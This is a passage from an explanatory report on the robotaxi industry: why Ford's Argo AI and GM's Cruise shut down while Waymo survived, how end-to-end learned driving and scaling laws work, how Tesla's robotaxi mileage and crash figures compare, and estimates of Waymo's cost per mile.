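Argo's founders, Brian Salesky and Peter Rander, had already worked on self-driving cars, Salesky helping to start Google's project and Rander working on Uber's. When Ford invested in 2017, it expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021, according to Just Auto. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which the partners valued at $1.6 billion. Quartz put Argo's value that July at $7.5 billion.

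In May 2022 Argo took the safety drivers out of some of its cars in Miami and Austin. The riders were Argo's own employees, though Smart Cities Dive called the program a robotaxi service. Argo laid off about 150 people in July and closed in October.

Ford left Argo AI because it did not expect a profit soon, not because of a crash. On Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), its chief executive, Jim Farley, cited the $100 billion estimate and said nobody had defined "a profitable business model at scale". Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which it could sell to more customers sooner. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, reported that Ford expected to wait more than five years for a return and to spend billions more. Argo could not find other investors, and Volkswagen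 withdrew after Ford.

Ford had $32 billion in cash at the time, so it could have continued. But the chief executives who made the 2020 deal had left both carmakers, and Farley said Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. A carmaker that expects it can buy a driving system later has much less reason to pay for ten years of research.

Farley also said that deploying Level 4 broadly would take major breakthroughs in sensors, computing and neural networks. In effect, he thought progress depended on new ideas. He was too pessimistic about the technology, since Cruise was already charging for driverless rides in San Francisco that month. His doubts about profit have held up better, because Waymo's division still loses money four years later.

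### Cruise and the San Francisco crash

Cruise had fewer than 50 people when General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 and later grew to 4,000, according to Fortune (2024). It chose to start in San Francisco, where driving is much harder than in the Phoenix suburbs. It began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by the end of the decade.

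Cruise showed signs of trouble before the crash that ended its California service. In August 2023 one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and California's DMV told the company to halve its fleet in San Francisco.

The most detailed account of the October crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver going about 22 miles an hour hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit her too.

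After hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on, dragging her. Just before the impact, its lidar detected only her raised leg, so the software registered a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane but kept moving because its map had the edge of the lane wrong. It stopped when one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

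By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had received information about the dragging. In meetings with federal and state regulators that day, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it, and waited for questions rather than mentioning it themselves. A poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise did not give the DMV a copy until ten days later. Meanwhile, Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that ended before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

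The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had meant to mislead them. This conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise and GM had hired the firm, which did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

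GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. NBC Washington reported that GM executives had once said the company would lead an $8 trillion market. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

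Barra also said robotaxis were not GM's core business. Axios' *Why GM scrapped its $50 billion robotaxi dream* (2024) added that higher interest rates had made long-term investments less attractive and that GM was having trouble selling cars in China. Like Ford, GM still had money. Between November 2023 and June 2024, it announced plans to buy back $16 billion of its own shares.

GM's reasons for closing Cruise would have applied to some extent without the crash, since Cruise was already losing billions. But the crash made them much stronger. Cruise lost its main market and most of its leaders, and GM was still funding it while Waymo expanded.

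### How Waymo removed its drivers

Around 2013 Google gave up on a highway system that drivers had to supervise, after employees testing it stopped paying attention to the road and one fell asleep. It decided to aim instead for a car that needed no driver. This delayed revenue for years but avoided depending on the kind of supervision that later failed at Uber.

Waymo then removed its safety drivers in stages. It began regular tests with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in November 2017, but the taxi service it opened there in December 2018 still had safety drivers. The public could not order driverless rides until October 2020. In San Francisco it started with safety drivers in 2021, offered driverless rides to employees in 2022, began charging for them in August 2023 and dropped its waiting list in June 2024. It opened to everyone in an 80-square-mile area of Los Angeles that November,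 according to KQED.

Waymo got faster with practice at moving from testing to public service. It took almost three years to go from its first regular driverless tests near Phoenix to a driverless service for the public. In Miami, it took about a year to go from the start of a new round of testing to carrying public riders.

Alphabet also faced pressure to stop. In November 2022, weeks after Argo closed, the hedge fund TCI urged Alphabet to cut Waymo's losses and pointed to Ford and Volkswagen's exit. Waymo laid off some staff a few months later. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not force the company to close Waymo.

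### Four more companies to compare

Apple, Zoox, Aurora and Baidu also spent heavily on self-driving vehicles, with very different results.

| Program | Owner | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's car | Apple | Apple canceled it in 2024 after about ten years and reportedly more than $10 billion. It never offered a ride to the public. |
| Zoox | Amazon, since 2020 | It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to invited riders in San Francisco that November. Rides were free because it still needed federal approval to charge for trips in a vehicle without a steering wheel. |
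| Aurora | Independent, with shares on the stock market | It began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, and it planned to remove observers during 2026. |
| Apollo Go | Baidu | It was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, mostly in China. |

These programs help to test six common explanations for Waymo's survival.

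**Sensors and maps** explain the least about why Waymo outlasted the others. Uber's test car had a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and a detailed map, and it detected Herzberg, the pedestrian it killed, in time to stop. Argo and Cruise had similar equipment. Cruise also had a map, though a map error contributed to its car dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco.

**Google's machine learning** probably helped more. Waymo could draw on Google's researchers and computers, and Baidu is also a search company with a large AI laboratory. But Cruise reached paid driverless rides without such a parent. Some of the worst known faults also came from how engineers had connected the parts of the software. Better neural networks might have recognized Herzberg sooner, but Uber's software might have saved her with its existing networks if it had kept the record of her earlier positions.

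**A head start** gave Waymo less of a technical lead than its age suggests. The later companies caught up quickly. Google took almost nine years to begin regular driverless tests, while Cruise took about seven and Argo about five and a half. One reason is that experienced people moved between companies. Salesky went from Google to Argo, and Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, co-founded Aurora. Anthony Levandowski took his experience to Uber, and Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets. (Uber settled in 2018 with shares worth about $245 million.)

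Waymo's head start still mattered when investors lost confidence in 2022, because a company that started later could run out of time even if it learned faster. By then Waymo had been giving driverless rides to the public for two years, while Argo had given none.

**A patient owner** is the explanation that best fits the four original cases. In 2023 Cruise lost about $2.7 billion before restructuring costs, more than a quarter of GM's $10.1 billion profit. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $4.1 billion, less than 6% of Alphabet's $73.8 billion profit. Alphabet's shareholders could therefore overlook such a loss more easily than GM's, who would notice it every quarter.

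But a patient owner is not enough. Apple was even richer than Alphabet and waited about ten years without getting a product. Aurora has survived without a wealthy parent, although Naughton and Raymunt reported that its shares fell about 80% in 2022. Progress can also make an owner patient. Alphabet had more reason than Ford to keep paying because its cars were already carrying the public.

**Safety practice** matters mostly because bad practice can destroy a company. It did great damage to Uber's unit and Cruise. Argo had no comparable scandal, but its owners closed it anyway. Waymo has been more careful than Uber was, but it has had safety failures too, including the school bus violations and the California freeway ban. After one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the NTSB investigated and federal regulators opened their own evaluation.

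Luck played a larger part than the companies' reputations suggest. In June 2018, three months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a Waymo safety driver fell asleep on a freeway near the company's headquarters, accidentally switched off the software and hit the median, but nobody was hurt. If the car had hit a person, people might now describe Waymo's safety culture much as they describe Uber's.

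Uber's fatal crash was probably the result of testing that was much more dangerous than ordinary driving, rather than bad luck alone. Its cars had driven some two to three million miles by March 2018. At the average American rate of one death per 92 million miles, the chance of a death over that distance is only 2% to 3%. The NTSB's findings also strongly favor dangerous testing over bad luck as the explanation.

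Cruise was unlucky that another driver hit a woman and knocked her in front of its car. The same thing could have happened to a Waymo. But Cruise's staff were responsible for failing to tell regulators what the car did next.

### What eight companies can show

Four companies cannot settle which of six explanations is right. Suppose that none of the six factors had any effect, and that each company had a 50% chance of having each factor. The chance that a given factor would be present at Waymo and absent at the other three is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the six would fit this pattern by accident is:

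1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 32%

An explanation may therefore fit all four cases by coincidence. More seriously, people proposed these explanations after they knew which company had survived. "Patient" and "careful" are matters of judgment, and people are tempted to apply them to the winner. The other four companies help, but they were not a random sample either. They are famous because they were rich, and the sample leaves out many small start-ups that failed early.

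The factors also depend on one another. Alphabet's wealth paid for its machine learning researchers and let Waymo delay its launch until the cars were safer. A company under pressure to show results has more reason to remove the second person from each test car, as Uber did. Waymo most plausibly lasted because its owner could absorb losses for more than fifteen years, and because Waymo was cautious and lucky enough to avoid a disaster before its service was established.

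Developing self-driving cars seems to require large sums of money, at least for the first companies to do it. None of these eight companies put a driverless vehicle on public roads cheaply, and Argo closed when nobody would fund the next stage. But money was clearly not enough. Apple reportedly spent almost three times what Waymo had spent by early 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service, and never offered rides to the public.

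## Learned driving and fleet data since 2023

Waymo and its three failed rivals all began with modular software and hand-written planning rules. Since 2023 the leading developers have moved toward end-to-end learned driving, in which one neural network, or several trained jointly, turns sensor data into a driving path. A neural network is a program controlled by millions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by training on examples. Developers can buy examples and computing power more reliably than good rules, so the change could have made progress depend more on how much they spend.

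### One left turn in two designs

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left at a green light with no arrow. An oncoming sedan is 200 feet away, traveling at 30 miles an hour.

In a modular system, the perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and speed. The prediction software estimates what each object will do. For example, it might give an approaching sedan a 90% chance of going straight and reaching the intersection in about four and a half seconds. The planning software then scores several possible paths, and if its engineers required a gap of six seconds, the car waits.

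If the sedan's driver slows down and waves the car through, the planner receives the sedan's new speed but not the wave, because the list has no place for it. Engineers could add a place for it, but they would have to change all three parts. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names these fixed connections as a weakness of modular systems, because engineers design them for situations they already have in mind. But mistakes are easier to trace in a modular system. After a bad turn, engineers can check whether the software missed the sedan, misjudged its path or allowed too small a gap.

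An end-to-end system takes in camera images and outputs a path, given as a series of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. Engineers don't write rules about how large a gap in traffic the car needs or how to respond when another driver waves. They train a network on many recorded turns until its paths resemble those of human drivers. If a wave helps predict when those drivers turned, the network can learn to respond to it. But if the car wrongly turns in front of an oncoming sedan, engineers have no gap rule to correct, so they have to collect or create similar examples and retrain the network.

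Waymo now combines the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that are trained together and pass one another both learned numerical summaries and explicit descriptions of objects such as cars and lanes. Separate software checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo considers this check essential because it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision.

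### Why copying human drivers is not enough

The simplest way to train a driving network is imitation learning. Engineers record what human drivers did in many situations and train the network to do the same. The network also copies drivers' bad habits. When Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's software in 2023, the car rolled through a stop sign, and a Tesla engineer said that only 0.5% of people stop completely, according to InsideEVs.

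A more basic problem is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting out of it. If the network steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera images look a little different from those in its training data. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the situations in that data.

Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps in a trip. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too. The chance that this has happened by step t is about tε when ε is very small, so the expected number of mistakes is:

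ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε ≈ T²ε/2

The expected number of mistakes therefore grows with the square of the trip's length. If the chance of a mistake is one in a million at each step, the expected number over a trip of 1,000 steps is 0.001 if mistakes are independent but 0.5 if they compound this way. Ross and Bagnell proved a general upper limit of T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this result.

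Their remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a network on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The network's mistakes now lead to situations for which it has been given the right answer. Under certain assumptions, including that the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected error grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where mistakes harm no one. On a real road, somebody has to keep the car from crashing while it makes the mistakes it will be trained on. Tesla's customers do this whenever they take over from its software, although a takeover supplies the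 right action only when the customer noticed a problem.

Simulation removes the danger and allows reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different actions and receives a reward or penalty for the results. The network can then practice recovering from situations that no human driver has recorded. Waymo trains its driving software this way. A separate Waymo AI system, the Critic, searches the records of the company's driverless cars for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, trains on them and tests the new version in simulation before putting it on the road.

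Reinforcement learning in simulation depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real driving. For example, a network may learn to exploit a simulated driver who always brakes in time. Waabi, a Canadian self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own comparison of the same driving in simulation and in reality. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026). Even a very realistic simulator could be wrong about the rare events that matter most.

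### The main learned systems

Tesla made the most abrupt change. Version 11 of its FSD software contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code to control the car, and Musk said version 12 had "basically none of that". Customers began receiving version 12 in early 2024. *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta* (Sanchez) described a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. Tesla kept the older software for highway driving until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

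Waymo's researchers published their end-to-end experiment, EMMA, in October 2024. They started with Gemini, Google's general AI model, which was already trained on a broad range of text and images. EMMA receives camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and it outputs the car's future path as coordinates written in text. The researchers trained it on 24 million driving scenarios from 203,000 hours of driving, and its predictions were still improving when they had used all the data.

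On Waymo's internal test, the best version of EMMA had an error of 0.54 meters when predicting the car's path over five seconds, compared with 0.63 meters for the best older model, even though the older models used much better information, including distances measured by lidar. On a public dataset called nuScenes, Gemini's existing training reduced the average error from 0.37 meters to 0.32 meters. Google's spending on a general AI model thus also improved a driving model.

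But EMMA was not ready to drive a taxi. It could not use lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional driving models. The researchers tested it open-loop, which means they compared its planned paths with recorded drives. Its mistakes never affected what happened next, so the test could not show whether small errors would compound.

Waymo's later system keeps the lidar and radar. One part combines data from all the sensors to react quickly, while a slower part, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the slower part can suggest another route even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo trains very large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them and run fast enough for use in a car.

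Waymo (2026) has also built a world model, a network that generates realistic simulated surroundings and changes them in response to the car's actions. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera images and lidar data. Engineers can simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo would have sensed. This helps with events the fleet has never recorded, although there may be no real recording to check the result against.

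Wayve, a London start-up founded in 2017, committed to end-to-end driving years before the larger companies. It plans to sell its software to carmakers instead of building its own taxis. It trained an early world model, GAIA-1, on 4,700 hours of driving. Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that developers use, released an open driving model, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026, along with a simulator and about 1,700 hours of driving data. Smaller companies can build on open models instead of starting from nothing, but those 1,700 hours are less than half a percent of what Waymo used in a single study.

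### Waymo's scaling-law study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives the best public evidence on whether more data and computing power lead to better driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They used seven amounts of computing power, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest.

The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all with Waymo's safety drivers at the controls. Each network received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users, including cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The inputs were the positions of objects, lanes and traffic lights, not raw camera images, so the study covers prediction and planning but not perception.

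The researchers measured each network's loss, which is high when the network considered what actually happened unlikely. With the best choice of network size at each budget, the loss fell along a curve of this form:

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

C is the computing power used for training, a and b are constants fitted to the results, and b is negative. L∞ is the part of the loss that more computing power does not reduce. Some of it may be real uncertainty, since nobody can predict perfectly whether a pedestrian will step off the curb. The researchers suspect that it mostly reflects the limits of their dataset, the overlap between training examples, and the simplicity of the inputs.

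They also worked out how to divide a larger budget between a bigger network and more data:

- best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63
- best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and needs about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers say the network grows 1.5 times as fast as the data, by which they mean the ratio of the exponents relating network size and data to computing power. The best driving networks were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computing power, and they needed much more data for their size. Their small size helps them run quickly on the car's own computer.

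A lower loss would be of little use if errors still compounded on the road, so the researchers tested the networks in closed-loop simulation. In each 30-second scenario, the network chose a new action ten times a second. It failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress along the route than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computing power failed less often, and the improvement followed a curve similar to the one for loss.

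This is encouraging for investors, because a company with such a curve can estimate what a larger computer will achieve before paying for it. In 2016, nobody could have made that estimate for hiring another hundred engineers to write rules. But improvement along the curve can be extremely expensive. If b were −0.1, halving the part of the loss that can still fall would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times, as much computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their budgets did not cover a wide enough range to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law. Their test could show that a larger network drives more like a person in difficult traffic, but it could not measure how often the network would cause a fatal crash.

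### Whether fleet data decides the race

Tesla's supporters often argue that it will win because millions of its cars can collect data. By the end of September 2026, it had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software, which also bring in income, according to 苏 (2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). No robotaxi company has close to this many cars on the road.

The scaling study supports part of the argument, since driving networks seem to need a great deal of data. It also found that a network can learn from watching other road users, and that ten miles of this were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. A car therefore collects useful examples from the traffic around it. However, the researchers recorded all of this data from Waymo vehicles, and ordinary cars with fewer sensors might collect less useful examples.

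The history of Waymo and Tesla is harder to reconcile with the claim that the largest fleet wins. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year it opened its driverless service. Tesla's customers had driven more than 7 billion miles with its supervised software by January 2026, when the company first removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis. Tesla took that step more than five years after Waymo, with about 350 times as many miles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla, which was trying to do without lidar and detailed maps, while Waymo started in an easy suburb. But it shows that a company can reach driverless service with far less data if it makes the problem easier in other ways.

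Extra miles also lose value quickly when they are all alike. Most driving consists of going straight, and one more recording of an empty highway adds almost nothing to a large dataset. Baniodeh and colleagues report that another study of end-to-end driving, by Zheng and colleagues in 2024, found large gains from increasing the share of rare situations in the training data. A huge fleet is therefore most useful for finding rare events. Tesla can search millions of cars for recordings of a mattress falling off a truck, whereas Waymo may have to simulate that event.

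Supervised miles are also poor evidence of what a car would do alone, because the owner takes over before many mistakes have consequences. Waymo describes the approach of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive by itself as a "false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in criticizing this approach, which Tesla is taking, but the criticism is sound when applied to testing. If an owner brakes because the car seems too close to a cyclist, nobody finds out whether the software would have braked half a second later.

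In late October 2026, Waymo had more than 300 million driverless miles and Tesla had about 3.3 million. Waymo was adding 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Tesla is catching up with Waymo faster than the totals suggest. It reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million on September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total was about 2 million at the end of September. If it reached 3.3 million around October 21, when Tesla reported its quarterly results, the cars averaged more than 400,000 miles a week over those three weeks. That would be about a tenth of Waymo's pace, up from roughly a fortieth in August.

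### Tesla's robotaxi service

The eight metropolitan areas where Tesla runs driverless cars are Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The service areas range from 690 square miles in Austin to 24 in Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla covers more than 1,000 square miles, every car still had a safety driver.

Tesla's registered robotaxi fleet in Texas has grown quickly. It had about 420 cars when Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. On November 10 it passed Waymo's fleet in the state's registry, with 1,302 vehicles to Waymo's 1,297, and by December 4 it had 1,958. Registration allows Tesla to use a car without a driver, but a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. In October Tesla had 811 registered cars in Texas. Even if they had driven all of Tesla's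 unsupervised miles, including those in Florida, each would have averaged little more than 500 miles a week, about half the average for a Waymo.

Tesla's safety record is much harder to judge than Waymo's. In July 2026 the company's head of AI said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That distance was too short to mean much, because at the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, about 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would have had a 54% chance of covering it without such a crash. Over 3.3 million miles they would have had about five, so Tesla's record is now long enough to show a large difference in either direction, but still far too short to compare deaths.

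Critics' figures are much worse. In January 2026 the electric-car news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. It put the rate for human drivers at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included. An employee who could intervene was in the car for almost all of Tesla's miles, so the software alone might have done worse.

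Electrek's estimate probably exaggerates the difference between Tesla's robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that most people would never mention, and Electrek had to infer Tesla's mileage from occasional company statements. City driving also involves more crashes than the national average. In the IIHS study of Waymo, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles of the kind people report to the police, or one every 246,000 miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is twice the human crash rate Electrek used. Waymo had one every 780,000 miles. A fair figure for Tesla would require separating serious crashes from trivial ones in the same way, and knowing the cars' exact mileage in each city.

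A second dispute concerns the supervised software. The pseudonymous analyst Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, used federal reports to count crashes in which airbags deployed. From January to September 2026 there were 414 off the highway, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. City driving, which is more dangerous, rose from 36% to 42% of the miles, but this explains only part of the increase because highway crashes rose too. If crash rates on both kinds of road had stayed constant, total mileage would have had to grow by roughly 145% to 190% to produce these counts. Subscriptions grew by 67%, which suggests that crash rates rose but does not prove it, because customers may also have used the software for more of their driving. The crashes also involved cars with human supervisors, who may have become less attentive as the software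 improved.

Motorhead says robotaxi crashes also rose faster than miles driven, but the fleet is so new that a few crashes can change the rate. Separately, federal regulators have sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards, and they are investigating allegations that its robotaxis ignore speed limits in school zones.

### What the new methods explain

Waymo removed its safety drivers before any of these systems existed. Its software was still modular, although many of the modules already contained neural networks. End-to-end learning was therefore not necessary for this first success, a driverless taxi in a carefully chosen place.

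Learned driving may explain some of Waymo's recent growth. The company took until January 2025 to complete its first 56.7 million driverless miles, and its cars now cover almost that distance every quarter. Waymo credits its newer AI with bringing the service to more riders faster, which is plausible because a network trained on data from several cities may need fewer new rules for the next one. But over the same period, Waymo raised more than $20 billion, bought thousands of cars and built up a crash record it could show regulators. It has not published a test comparing its old and new software under the same conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

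Tesla is better evidence for the new methods. For years it had cameras on a large fleet while its engineers wrote planning rules by hand, and it never got close to removing the driver. About two years after customers first received version 12 of its software, Tesla began carrying passengers without a monitor. In January 2025, data volunteered by Tesla owners still showed only 40 miles of city driving between critical interventions, up from 21 with earlier software, according to Fortune. These volunteers may not be typical drivers.

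Tesla had also put more powerful computers in its cars, which seem to have been necessary. In April 2026 Musk admitted that cars with the previous computer, which Tesla had sold from 2019 as ready for full self-driving, could not drive unsupervised. Learned driving let Tesla use better chips and more video to improve its cars' driving much more effectively than hand-written rules ever had.

The new methods have done less to speed up the last stage, when a company has to show that its car is safe. Waymo's failures with school buses and freeway construction zones came after it had moved to learned systems. Retraining can add to the work, because a network trained to handle construction cones better may behave differently at a left turn, so engineers have to test both.

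## What it costs to run a driverless taxi service

A company whose car can safely drive itself still has to build a taxi business in each city. Waymo usually starts by having people drive the streets to map them, according to *Waymo’s robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*. The cars then drive themselves, first with a safety driver and later with nobody aboard. Employees get the first driverless rides, then journalists and some customers, and eventually anyone with the app.

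### Opening a city

With more money, a company can hire more drivers to speed up the mapping and pay for depots where staff charge and clean the cars. Waymo leaves much of that work to contractors such as Moove, according to Sacra.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that Waymo tests its cars in each new city by comparing their driving with a proven baseline, looking for local differences and adjusting the software if necessary. To prepare for snow in Denver, Waymo trained in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, according to Quartz (2026). A company can pay to send cars wherever it is snowing, but it still has to wait for winter.

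Permits can take even longer. In California, a company needs permission from the DMV to drive its cars on public roads and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies may test with a safety driver and six without one, but only Waymo has a permit to deploy.

Waymo's latest expansion in California took almost nine months to get through the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The DMV approved it on November 21, 2025. Waymo then took 68 days to apply to the commission, which took another 198 days to approve the application. The commission had taken only 42 days to approve an expansion in 2024 and 54 days to approve another in 2025.

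This time the commission's staff asked for more information about children riding alone and passenger safety during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had also protested, fearing that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked traffic during San Francisco's power cut. It wanted cities to have a say. The staff ruled that these were not valid grounds for a protest because the commission had already settled the policy.

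While Waymo waited, it could not charge Californians for rides in its new vehicle, the Chinese-made Ojai, so the rides were free, as Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported. The delay seems to have set back the San Diego launch only slightly. Waymo had told CBS News to expect the first riders there in mid-2026, and they started on September 1. Denver and Tampa, which needed no permission from California, opened the same day.

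The last wait is between the first invited riders and opening to everyone, and its length has varied a lot:

| City | First public riders in 2026 | Open to everyone | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego and Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks |
| Orlando | February 24 | April 15 | 7 weeks |
| Nashville | April 7 | By the end of June | Up to 12 weeks |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 23 weeks |
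| Houston | February 24 | By August 21 | Up to 25 weeks |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 33 weeks |

(Waymo also opened Miami to everyone on April 15, which makes Houston the tenth city where anyone could order a ride.)

The number of cars doesn't explain why some cities opened to everyone sooner than others. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg figures showing that Dallas had about 100 cars for 50 square miles. San Diego and Tampa each had only dozens for an area of the same size, but opened to everyone much sooner.

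A bigger budget therefore helps a company more with opening many cities at once than with opening any one of them, and Waymo has opened to its first riders in as many as four cities on a single day. But the service in a newly opened city is small. Over half of Waymo's fleet was in San Francisco, which had more than 1,200 cars, and Los Angeles, which had more than 900.

### What a mile costs

Waymo does not publish its cost per mile, so outsiders must estimate it. The vehicle is the largest cost. The Jaguar I-Pace, which makes up much of the older fleet, costs about $70,000 before Waymo adds its equipment and about $150,000 after, according to *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*. The Ojai is based on a minivan that costs about $40,000, and it has 13 cameras, compared with the Jaguar's 29.

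Live in the Future, a little-known website, offers a rare item-by-item estimate of Waymo's costs. It implies a price of $175,000 for an equipped Jaguar and $100,000 for an Ojai, spread over four years. It also assumes that each car drives 120 miles a day, or 43,800 miles a year. These figures are assumptions and do not come from Waymo's accounts.

| Yearly cost per car | Jaguar | Ojai | Ojai, per mile |
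|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $43,750 | $25,000 | 57¢ |
| Insurance | $8,000 | $8,000 | 18¢ |
| Operations and cleaning | $5,000 | $5,000 | 11¢ |
| Maintenance | $5,000 | $4,000 | 9¢ |
| Remote assistance | $1,867 | $1,867 | 4¢ |
| Charging | $1,825 | $1,825 | 4¢ |
| Total | $65,442 | $45,692 | $1.04 |

The Jaguar comes to $1.49 a mile. Both figures fall if the cars drive further, because the same depreciation and insurance costs are spread over more miles. Waymo's cars average about 1,000 miles a week, which would bring the Ojai down to about 91 cents a mile.

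In February 2026, Waymo had 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock for 3,000 cars, which is about 204 hours of their time per car each year. The yearly figure of $1,867 per car for remote assistance therefore works out to about $9 an hour, which is plausible only if many of the assistants work in countries with low wages. Remote staff are not what makes a robotaxi expensive, though, because even at $25 an hour they would cost nearly 12 cents a mile, which is less than insurance.

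Other assumptions matter more. *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday*, also from Live in the Future, puts Waymo's cost at only 64 cents a mile.

A taxi with a human driver can use a cheaper car, but the operator has to pay the driver. By the same website's estimates, an ordinary $45,000 electric car costs about 62 cents a mile to run, and a person sitting in it to monitor the software adds 46 cents, for a total of $1.08. The 46 cents looks too low for city driving. A driver who earns $20 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time costs $1.33 a mile, which would make the total $1.95.

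By these estimates, an Ojai costs between half as much to run as a human-driven car and about the same. A Jaguar could cost more than a human-driven car, because its equipment can cost more than the driver it replaces.

### Miles without a passenger

A taxi earns money only when someone is riding in it, so the cost that matters is:

cost per passenger mile = cost per mile / share of miles with a passenger

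Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them without a rider. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride. The table shows how the Ojai's estimated cost changes with the share of miles driven with a passenger.

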